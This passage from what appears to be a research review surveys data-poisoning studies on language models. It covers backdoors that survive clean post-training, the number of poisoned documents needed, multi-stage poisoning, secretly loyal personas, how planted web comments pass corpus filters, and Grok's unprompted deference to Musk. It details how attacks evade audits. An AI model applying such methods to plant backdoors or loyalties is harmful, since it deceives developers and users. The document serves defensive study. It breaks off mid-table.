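In most of the experiments described so far, the people who wrote the documents also chose the later training, and many added the documents near its end. An attacker who can only publish text on the web can do neither. Several studies have tested this weaker position by scattering hostile text through a pretraining corpus and then post-training the model on clean data. They planted backdoors and simple biases instead of characters, so they show how well hostile material can last, but not whether a persona could last the same way.

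### Early tests of persistence

Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2024. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied SFT and DPO with clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The attack that made models produce gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and it persisted through post-training even when the researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.001%. Another attack made models repeat the private instructions in their prompts, and larger models were more vulnerable to it.

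The belief attack, which made models prefer one product or accept a false fact, also persisted. It needed no trigger, so it is the closest of the four attacks to a disposition. But the researchers tested it only with new questions about the same comparisons that appeared in the poison. A model that ranks one brand of printer above another may not favor the company that makes it more generally.

The jailbreak attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. After post-training, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. The trigger still affected them, but it often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too limited to learn such a complex response. Post-training also worked directly against this attack, because it included examples of safe answers to harmful requests but none involving the gibberish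 trigger.

### Number of documents or share of the corpus

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a share of the corpus. If an attack's success depends on that share, attacks become harder as developers train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus, again to make models produce gibberish. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250.

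The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares their share of the training data for the smallest and largest models. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed in the largest model's data to match the share in the smallest model's.

| Model | Training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
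| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

An attacker poisoning a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need about 124,000 documents if the required share stays constant, but still only 250 if the required number does. Nobody has tested whether the number stays constant at that scale. If it does, adding clean text does not protect a model, and filters have to be extremely thorough, because a filter that removes 90% of an attacker's 2,500 documents would leave the 250 needed.

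Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The trigger's absence from ordinary text probably also helps the attacker, because no clean document teaches the model a different response to it. An invented character would also be absent from ordinary text, but false claims about a famous company would have to compete with it, as false statements did in Churina and colleagues' experiment. Whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters may therefore depend on how much of the remaining text is related to the planted subject.

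The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put a simple backdoor into OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an attack success rate of 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If activating a persona in post-training also takes a fixed number of examples, a large post-training dataset would not deter an attacker. But all the poisoned examples in this experiment contained a trigger that set them apart from the clean ones. Examples meant to activate a persona would have to resemble the clean data, and the model might learn something different from the mixture.

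Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples that gave outdated names for birds, all marked with the same cue. When the cue appeared in later prompts, the model answered in the persona of someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 similar examples with modern names and no cue raised this to 71.9%, apparently because the contrast taught the model to link the persona to the cue. A developer who tested a model trained only on the 600 examples would have badly underestimated their effect. In a related experiment, unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, so clean data can help or hinder the attacker depending on what it contains.

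Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models behind their 250-document result, which is an important limitation. In a separate experiment, they planted a different simple backdoor in a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that directly contradicted it brought its success rate close to zero. A developer could not write such examples on purpose without knowing what the backdoor did.

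Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents.

### A backdoor in a software agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of a pretraining attack, following a harmful action through every later stage of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as agents that carry out computer tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker whenever it encountered a trigger.

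Hu and colleagues pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained it on only clean data, with about 144,000 examples for SFT, about 9,400 preference pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for GRPO. They repeated the whole process three times for each model size and kind of poison.

The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. One could occur naturally in a user's request, while an attacker would have to insert the other into something the agent reads. The test used about 1,000 new prompts for each kind. The agent tried each prompt 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if the harmful command appeared in at least one attempt. The table gives the average success rates for the naturally occurring trigger.

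| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Lowest and highest run after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5%, 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4%, 83.5% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9%, 96.7% |

With the inserted trigger, the final rates were much lower, at 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Both sets of rates rose with model size, but the smaller models' results varied so much between runs that their averages are only rough estimates.

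Counting any success in 32 tries makes a rare behaviour look common. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of issuing the command on each try, it would do so at least once in 32 tries about 48% of the time. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by noting that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try, the final rates for the naturally occurring trigger were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. The largest model was therefore unreliable for an attacker, but a user who triggered it twice would more likely than not be harmed.

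The controls show that the poison caused this behaviour. Models trained without poison never issued the command, even with the trigger present. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on 300 ordinary requests for terminal commands. Hu and colleagues also removed the inserted trigger from the same tasks, and the command then appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. They report no such test for the naturally occurring trigger, so it is less certain that similar requests without it would be safe.

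The poison also left the models' abilities intact, so a developer who relied on capability tests would have had no reason to suspect it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After GRPO, they chose the right program to run 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, and wrote the exact command expected 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%.

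These results make the figure of 250 documents look less general. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the success rate was 0.0% every time. Their documents averaged roughly 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. But even 2,500 of these shorter documents, which contain slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, gave final success rates of at most 1.4%.

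The same number of poisoned documents also gave different results across model sizes. With the inserted trigger, 50,000 documents produced final rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the spread, and the amount of clean text also differed. Still, a behaviour that has to survive post-training and appear as a correct command seems to need far more poison than gibberish does. A persona is more complex still, and 0.1% of this corpus was already about 500,000 documents.

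### Behaviour that appears after clean fine-tuning

In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the average attack success rate rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after SFT, although the SFT data contained nothing from the attacker. Hu and colleagues explain that pretraining had taught the models to associate the trigger with the command, but they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. SFT then taught them to answer requests as agents, which let them act on that association. DPO and GRPO had little effect on the success rate.

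This is a problem for monitoring each stage separately. A reviewer who ran the same test on the pretrained model would usually have seen only a faint sign of the attack, and a reviewer who read every fine-tuning example would have found nothing because that data was clean. The backdoor became easy to demonstrate only in the fine-tuned model, and only for someone who knew the trigger.

The low scores after pretraining partly reflect the use of a chat test. A pretrained model can continue a document even if it cannot hold a conversation, so a tester might have revealed the association by giving it the opening of a suitable technical text. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test. The chat test did reveal the behaviour in one of the three 4-billion-parameter models, which already had a success rate of 85.0% after pretraining. The other two were below 5%.

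The persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also had little measurable effect until fine-tuning, and its effect then depended largely on fine-tuning with answers that matched the persona. In the agent experiment, any training in how to respond to requests seems to have been enough. An attacker who plants a fixed response may therefore be able to rely on the developer's own training to complete the attack, but one who plants a persona probably also has to supply some of the later training data.

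### Stated rules and imitated conversations

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger. Others stated the rule linking the trigger to the response in ordinary prose, an approach based on synthetic document fine-tuning. In the largest models, the final success rate for the naturally occurring trigger was 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with imitated conversations. For the inserted trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

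The researchers suggest that the model learned a habit from the conversations, and that clean conversations then overwrote it. They think the model learned the content of the prose as fact, which nothing in post-training contradicted. This explanation fits the evidence that models can use implanted facts in unfamiliar tasks.

But the two sets of documents also differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety helped models use implanted facts in indirect reasoning. The conversations also used chat formats different from the one used in post-training. Hu and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

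The advantage of stated rules may also depend on how simple the rule is. A single sentence can fully specify a fixed response, but not how a loyal agent should behave in every situation. An attacker describing a character might also need to include worked examples, which made the documents more effective in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiments.

Poison written as prose is harder to filter, because a developer can't find it by searching for text that looks like a conversation with an assistant. Searching for the unwanted behaviour itself may not be enough either. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) taught pretrained models a secret response that never appeared in the training data, by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens with mathematically optimised text.

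### A preference without a trigger

Backdoors survive post-training more easily than a bias that applies in every conversation on a topic, because clean data rarely contains the backdoor's trigger and so rarely corrects the response. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of poisoning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on clean safety and chat examples from the Olmo 3 project.

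For each new question, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company or to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, models favoured that company when 0.1% of their pretraining tokens were poisoned, compared with clean models of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Bias after pretraining | Bias after clean SFT |
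|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Pretraining produced about the same bias at every model size, but the larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40%, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The poison in these tests was formatted as a labelled conversation. When the researchers removed the labels, leaving a plain question followed by its answer, SFT removed all of the bias from the largest model. This is consistent with the success of prose in the agent experiment, because the unlabelled text still gave examples of answers and did not state a general rule.

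The trend with model size is the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues found, for several possible reasons. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same corpus, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text and therefore more poison. The model sizes in the two studies barely overlap. One study counted harmful commands over many tries, and the other compared probabilities. The most relevant difference for persona poisoning may be the trigger, because ordinary fine-tuning can gradually change how a model compares companies without changing its response to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

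Zhang and colleagues did find that similar preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different fine-tuning data and many more comparisons, and they counted any measurable effect as persistence. Together, the two studies suggest that a planted preference can survive clean post-training but may become too weak to be very useful. A loyalty meant to influence a model all the time could fade in the same way unless later data reinforced it.

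### From a triggered response to a persona

A model with a broad loyalty has to decide when and how to help its principal, whereas a backdoor produces a fixed response. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model also has to weigh the risk of detection. A persona would have to guide all these decisions.

Hu and colleagues' agents showed a little of this flexibility. The naturally occurring trigger was a general pattern, and after SFT the largest models responded to new instances of it about as often as to instances from the poisoned documents (92.0% compared with 92.2%), so they had learned more than a list of cues. But their response was always essentially the same command. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether an attacker could plant behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string, such as writing subtle security flaws suited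 to each program the agent edits.

The high success rates therefore can't serve as estimates for a persona. They measure how often a model recalls one response, whereas a loyal character would need a different response in each situation and would sometimes be right to do nothing. A persona would also be harder to confine to the intended situations. The backdoored agents almost never misbehaved without the trigger, but a model that decides for itself when to help its principal could misjudge a situation and reveal its loyalty during ordinary testing.

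None of these studies added later examples designed to activate what the documents had planted. The agent experiment also left out midtraining, when developers give selected text more weight, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on the poison is unknown. Midtraining on clean text might weaken a planted association before post-training begins. But if the poisoned documents passed the selection, the model would see them again in a much smaller corpus.

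## Experiments that poison more than one stage

Hu and colleagues describe research on poisoned pretraining and poisoned post-training as separate lines of work. The most direct test of combining poison from different stages, by Sanderson and colleagues, used only post-training stages. They asked whether attacks that seem negligible alone can succeed together.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and preference data

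Sanderson and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tried three training sequences: SFT then DPO, SFT then PPO, and SFT then DPO then PPO. The attacker wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and refuse harmful requests that didn't.

The SFT data combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison an example, the researchers added the trigger to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For DPO and PPO, they used a public set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added the trigger to some of these prompts and swapped the two answers, so that training favoured the worse one. In the PPO sequence, the swapped pairs corrupted the reward model.

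The attacker's budget at each stage is the percentage of examples the attacker can replace. For SFT, this is a percentage of only the 4,500 refusal examples, so a 2% budget is 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of all the SFT data. For preference training, it is a percentage of all the preference pairs.

The researchers then gave the models 250 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and judged by hand how often the models complied. They counted both bare offers to help and detailed instructions as compliance. To tell the two apart, they also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

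### Weak attacks that succeed together

Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave an attack success rate above 90% with the trigger and close to zero without it. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced the triggered rate to almost zero in every model. Anyone who tested only the finished model, even with the right trigger, would have concluded that the attack had failed.

The table compares poisoning neither stage, one stage and both. The percentages in brackets are the poisoning budgets, and the DPO results are for the smallest Qwen model.

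| Poisoned data | Success rate after DPO | Success rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | Near zero |
| SFT only | 0% (up to 4%) | Near zero (2%) |
| Preference data only | 92.8% (1.5%) | Near zero (5%) |
| Both | 100% (0.5% SFT, 1% preference) | High in the larger models (2% SFT, 5% preference) |

Sanderson and colleagues call the DPO result additive, because more poison at either stage can strengthen the attack, and the PPO result complementary, because the attack works only if both stages contain poison. "Additive" is a little misleading, since SFT poison alone achieved nothing after clean DPO. The clearer difference is that poisoned preference data alone could succeed with DPO but not with PPO.

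Splitting the DPO budget modestly raised the success rate, from 92.8% to 100% (18 more of the 250 requests), and the model reached a high rate earlier in training. The division between stages mattered more than the total. A budget of 2% for SFT and 0.5% for preference data gave a success rate of only 60.8%. The comparison also does not hold the number of poisoned examples fixed, because the datasets differ in size. An SFT budget of 0.5% is only about 23 examples.

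Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the false reassurance a developer gets from testing an attack on one stage while the other stages are clean. The PPO sequence illustrates this better than the DPO sequence, because neither of its attacks did much alone. In the DPO sequence, preference poison at 1.5% succeeded on most requests by itself, so the illusion appears only with smaller amounts of poison.

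The success of the PPO attack also depended on the model. The smallest Qwen model resisted it even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, which they attribute to its limited capacity, but the paper also labels a grid of successful PPO attacks as coming from this model. The evidence from Llama is clearer. Llama's scores with and without the trigger diverged only when both stages contained poison, and about 23 poisoned SFT examples were enough if 5% of the preference pairs were also poisoned.

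### Whether clean training erases the first attack

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without removing it, but their two-stage experiments do not quite establish this. In every successful run, the preference data was also poisoned, so none of these runs showed the backdoor returning after clean preference training.

The three-stage sequence is a better test. The researchers poisoned the SFT data, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned pairs. The poisoned PPO stage mostly did not restore the backdoor in either Llama or the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they poisoned the DPO data instead, the backdoor lasted into PPO.

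An attacker who plants something early and hopes to activate it much later may fail, because one clean stage in between was enough to defeat this attack. But that stage trained the models to prefer harmless answers, which directly opposes a backdoor for harmful ones. Ordinary training would oppose a secretly loyal persona less directly.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

The successful combinations all used the same trigger at both stages, as a single attacker or a coordinated group would. Sanderson and colleagues also tested the case of two attackers working independently with different triggers. They poisoned 1% of Llama's refusal examples with one trigger and 1% of its preference pairs with the other, then scored its answers to 100 harmful requests for each combination of triggers.

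After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the preference attacker's trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same scores as the preference attacker's trigger alone, so the attacks did not reinforce each other and the later one dominated. After PPO, with 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, the SFT attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the preference attacker's trigger had almost none.

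In a persona attack, the shared character would replace the shared trigger. The later examples would have to fit the character in the documents, which is much easier to arrange if the same people write both. These results therefore make it seem less likely that two strangers would complete such an attack by accident.

### From backdoors to personas

In these experiments, both stages taught the same response to the same trigger, so the second only had to reinforce the first. In a persona attack, the second-stage examples would instead have to bring out a loyalty that none of them shows. Sanderson and colleagues suggest studying how poison in pretraining interacts with poison in post-training, but did not test this.

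The attack also had a simpler goal than installing a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a sophisticated loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same poisoning method might install either. If they are right, the results could become more relevant as models improve. However, even a capable model does not learn whom to be loyal to from a few dozen examples of compliance with harmful requests.

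The poisoned SFT examples are openly harmful, but the swapped preference pairs are harder to spot. In one of the paper's examples, both answers to a question about vaccine hesitancy are mild, so a reviewer might mistake the swap for ordinary disagreement between raters. However, every poisoned example at both stages contains the same trigger phrase, so a search for repeated phrases could find it, whereas harmless examples that match an invented character need not share any wording.

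Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because its usual form needs no outside preference labels that an attacker could poison. Other researchers have poisoned GRPO when untrusted computers generate some of the answers, but Sanderson and colleagues assume that the developer runs all the training. Their argument is weaker when another language model scores the answers, because an attacker might have poisoned that model. GRPO may also leave earlier poison in place. It barely weakened the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agents.

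### Hidden behaviour that harmless fine-tuning brings out

A persona attack needs harmless later data to bring out harmful behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed that this is possible when the attacker controls the starting model. They altered the weights of small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, so that each seemed normal until a user fine-tuned it. The user's data contained no poison, and the attacker did not need to know which data the user would choose.

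One altered model complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, about the same as the unaltered version. After fine-tuning on maths problems, it complied with 95%, compared with 24% for the unaltered version. In another test, a model began inserting a brand name into up to 65% of its answers, but fine-tuning on general instructions kept the rate below 1% because those examples directly counteracted the behaviour.

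A reviewer could inspect both the released model and the fine-tuning data and find nothing wrong. But the attacker changed the weights directly, using simulated fine-tuning as a guide. Someone who can only add documents to a training corpus has far less control over the weights, and the experiment does not show that ordinary prose could have the same effect. The attack mainly endangers people who download a model from an untrusted source and fine-tune it.

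### Tests of the full two-stage attack

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have installed an invented persona through documents and then activated it with harmless fine-tuning. The closest experiments each leave out part of the attack.

*Story Imprinting* comes close to testing activation, but with prompts instead of fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model on stories about two types of helpful character, who reacted to the same cue with different odd habits. One type was also sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers used system prompts to bring out more of those traits, the model mostly showed more of that type's odd habit and less of the other's.

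Harmless traits can therefore bring out another trait that the stories linked to them. The later examples in a split attack are supposed to work the same way, but whether fine-tuning on harmless traits would bring out the linked trait is untested. The linked trait here was also a harmless habit rather than a loyalty.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* measured how often a harmful trait carries over from stories to the model without a second stage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character was insulted and began to give subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

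The harmful advice varied with the situation, and the test situations did not appear in the stories, so the model had learned something closer to a disposition than a fixed response. Stories can also convey a trait without stating it. After stories in which characters showed a dislike of spreadsheet work only through body language, a model chose that work over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. A filter that looks for explicit statements of a character's motives would miss such stories.

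An attacker would also benefit from making the character resemble the assistant. In one comparison, the model adopted the habit of helpful characters in about 50% of conversations, compared with about 10% for dismissive characters. But all these stories were fine-tuning data for finished models, mostly written as replies to a user who had asked for a story. The results do not show that a few stories scattered through a pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

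*Special Persona Training*, a progress report on a project to write stories for AI training, describes an experiment with an invented persona. The project produced 40,000 stories (about half a billion tokens) about angelic beings who are always helpful to humanity. Geodesic, a research group, trained a model on the stories and used a system prompt to tell it that it was one of these beings. The aim was to sidestep the many existing stories about treacherous AI. The report describes the results as mildly positive.

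Here an explicit instruction, rather than fine-tuning, activated the persona. Blunt, repetitive statements that the beings were good seemed to work better than the stories, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding about clear, direct documents.

Other experiments poison only post-training. Research on weird generalization, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), activated a Hitler persona, but ordinary pretraining text already describes Hitler at length. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first models built to have narrow secret loyalties, which were installed by fine-tuning alone.

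Model Spec Midtraining and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* combine documents with fine-tuning for benign purposes. The second also gives some idea of how long an activated persona lasts. After fine-tuning had attached the persona to the assistant, the researchers trained the models on 60,000 educational chemistry examples. All the models made worse choices on the constitution test and the moral dilemmas afterward, but those that had seen the persona throughout pretraining still chose better than the others.

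Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning set restored most of the lost performance. An attacker could not rely on this, because those examples were written to express the persona and a developer would have no reason to keep supplying such data. More safety training in general might not remove a persona. When the researchers varied the share of safety prompts in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60%, the persona's advantage on the value tests hardly changed, although all the answers in that data expressed the persona.

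How often the pretraining data mentions a trait may also matter. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed all mention of that article from the fine-tuning data and checked whether the trained model still cited it. The model cited four of them, but not the fifth, which the pretraining comments had rarely cited. If a loyalty behaves similarly, an attacker could not hide it in a few passing remarks and expect later training on the character's other traits to bring it out.

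Kwon proposed running the same post-training attack with and without the earlier documents, then comparing how much poisoned data it needs and how easily an audit detects that data. Sanderson and colleagues' on/off design would also help. A model trained only on the documents would show whether the persona leaks out early, and one trained only on the later examples would show whether the documents are needed. The later examples would also have to omit the loyalty and make up a small share of otherwise ordinary data. No experiment has yet combined these conditions with an invented persona.

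Someone may have run such a test without publishing it. When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* objected that this research could help attackers, one of the agenda's authors suggested building secretly loyal models and publishing the findings, but not how the models were made.

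## Evidence from real web data and released models

None of the studies described so far reports a confirmed case of multi-stage poisoning outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully poisoned model would seem normal, and most developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to check. The real-world evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how much planted text would pass through a real data pipeline, and users have found released models showing loyalties or identities that their developers never announced.

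### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Experiments on poisoned pretraining usually begin with the poison already in the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an outsider's text would get that far. They studied public comment sections, which let people add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extracted text keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

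The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate all three, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release. They replaced existing comments in the saved pages with short poisoned questions and answers, without posting anything on real websites, and then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
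|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The biggest loss comes at the first step. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time. Souly and colleagues installed a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Getting that many into the corpus at these rates would take about 190,000 attempts on random pages or 6,300 on pages with comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

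However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Hu and colleagues' attack on software agents failed with 250 documents about four times that long, so 250 comments would probably have little effect.

Installing a character would take far more text. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually adopted false beliefs after one to five million tokens, under favourable conditions. At 50 tokens per comment, that amounts to 20,000 to 100,000 surviving comments, which would require 500,000 to 2.5 million attempts on pages with comments. The 41 million tokens that Li and colleagues used in their email-agent tests would require about 21 million attempts. An attacker could instead publish whole articles, but HalfLife has not been applied to those.

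The real success rate could be lower. Graf and colleagues could not tell which sites block automated posting. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Other developers' crawlers and filters may also give different results.

The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Of the pages with poisoned comments, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. Advertisements were useless for poisoning. Browsers load them separately, so the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million ad slots in the crawled pages.

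### Ordinary prose and planted strings

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This removes planted strings much more often than ordinary claims. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them, while random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in only 1.2%. In pages meant to install a jailbreak, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time, and the backdoor can't work unless the model is trained on the trigger.

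Persona documents are more like the company claims, because their effect depends on their meaning rather than their exact wording. An attack with many such documents could still work if a third of their claims were lost, provided the rest described a consistent character. Rewriting would therefore be a weak defence against a persona, even though it stops many simpler attacks. The attacker's main problem would be volume, since moderators and developers would have many chances to notice hundreds of thousands of comments on one theme.

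Poison could also spread when one model writes training data for another. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that models poisoned by standard methods passed the poison into fewer than 0.1% of the samples they wrote, because ordinary prompts rarely touched on the poisoned subject. The poison did spread when an attack designed for this purpose hid it inside otherwise normal answers. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes another such attack that works across different models. A secretly loyal model would probably pass on little of its loyalty this way, since most prompts have nothing to do with its principal.

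### Test poison in a released model

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers deliberately added two kinds of harmless poison to the pretraining data. The first was a set of false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. The second was a backdoor meant to make the model answer English questions in German when a certain string appeared. The training data for the backdoor was 50 conversations, each included twice.

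The team added no poison to the post-training data, to test whether the effects would last without reinforcement. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the report, lists the poison in the data for the first two of five pretraining stages. The larger model then trained on about six trillion more tokens, and the smaller one, which skipped the second stage, on about eight trillion. No experiment described earlier followed poison with nearly as much clean text.

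As of December 2026, apparently no one has published results on whether either kind of poison persisted. The team has released the poisoned documents and the models, including versions saved during training, so outsiders could test this. It would not be surprising if the backdoor had vanished, since 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments even without post-training. Its survival would be strong evidence that a small number of early documents can matter at a realistic scale, though only for a fixed response.

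### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's views. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Grok searched Musk's posts on X and answered "Israel". MacRumors (2025), in *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, described another answer on the conflict in which 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

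The system prompt contained no instruction to do this, and it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Another user reported a run in which Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok consulted a wider range of sources and wrote a long comparison.

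xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had built it, the model then searched for what the company or Musk had said, so that its answer would match. xAI added an instruction to the system prompt telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, as reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

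This is not evidence of an attack, because nothing suggests that anyone deliberately trained Grok to defer to Musk, and the model's visible reasoning fits xAI's explanation. But outsiders could not fully check that explanation because xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing.

The Grok case shows that something resembling an allegiance can arise from ordinary facts. Grok needed only information about who had built it and who owned the company, because Musk's opinions were already on the web. This supports the commenter who told Kwon that models already have enough information about famous principals to serve them. It also suggests that planted documents could work without describing a loyal character, by changing what a model learns about its own origins. Users caught Grok easily because they could see it searching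 for Musk's views, but a model that had absorbed its principal's views in training would leave no such record.

### Models that call themselves Claude

*Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models with 32 short prompts each and found that 38 identified themselves as a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 39% of its responses and sometimes introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes said in Chinese that it was ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

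One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Another possible cause is that the web contains many conversations with chatbots, and a model with no firm identity may adopt a familiar one. Neither explanation involves an attacker planting a persona. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, it chose that data itself to improve its model.

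In July 2026, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested whether two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, had picked up Claude's character or only its name. The researchers used a one-line system prompt to tell these two and five other models that they were Claude, then looked for changes in behaviour. If a model had learned a separate Claude persona, the prompt should have brought it out.

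| | GLM, no prompt | GLM, told it is Claude | Kimi, no prompt | Kimi, told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
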